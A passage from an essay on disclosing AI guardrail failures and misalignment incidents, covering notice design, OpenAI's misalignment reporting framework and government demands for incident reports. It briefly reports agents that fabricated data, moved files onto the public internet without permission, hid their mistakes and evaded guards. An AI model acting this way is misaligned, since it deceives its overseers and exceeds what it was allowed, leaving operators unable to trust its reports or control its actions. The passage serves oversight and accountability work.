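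The 35 hours are a reason to write a better notice. Programmers can soon stop reading every command if the notice includes a convincing test result, but if it says only that "the issue has been resolved", they have to test the guard themselves or keep reading.

People who receive a notice about every trivial fault will stop opening them, just as they stop reading permission prompts. A sensible limit is to notify everyone who relied on the control while it wasn't working, and record the failure without notifying anyone else. Describing a security fault before the repair is ready may help an attacker, but the vendor can usually tell operators which protection to stop relying on without explaining how to get past it.

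### OpenAI's reporting framework

Companies can also commit to disclosure in advance. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misalignment, where a model's goals or actions diverge from what people intended. With it, the company released six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. According to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026), agents in these cases had made up data, moved files onto the public internet without permission and hidden their mistakes.

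The disclosure framework followed criticism of OpenAI's silence. OpenAI had confirmed its role in an incident involving a German wiki full of agents, and its leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU code of practice OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the incident did not fit neatly into either category.

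Outsiders can hold OpenAI to a public commitment, and other developers can learn from the reports what to test for. But the framework is voluntary, and OpenAI investigates its own models. A public report also does not replace a message to the people affected. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach when it launched the framework, but the public learned of it from Albanese eight days later.

For someone who runs guardrails, the main limitation is that the reports are about model behaviour. An agent evading a guard is misalignment. But if an update disables the guard and the agent then deletes nothing important, the model has done nothing unusual, so a rule about model behaviour might not cover the failure. Boeing similarly did not consider the missing alert on the 737 MAX a safety problem.

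Governments have begun to ask for faster notice. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a White House task force demanded in October that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The demand followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website. The task force then put an official in charge of designing a reporting process, and three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

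A team can fill the gap for its own guardrails with a rule that counts notice deadlines from the first failed proof test, whether or not anyone has found damage. The programmer's team might require a first notice within an hour to everyone whose agents depend on the guard, and a fuller one within a day.
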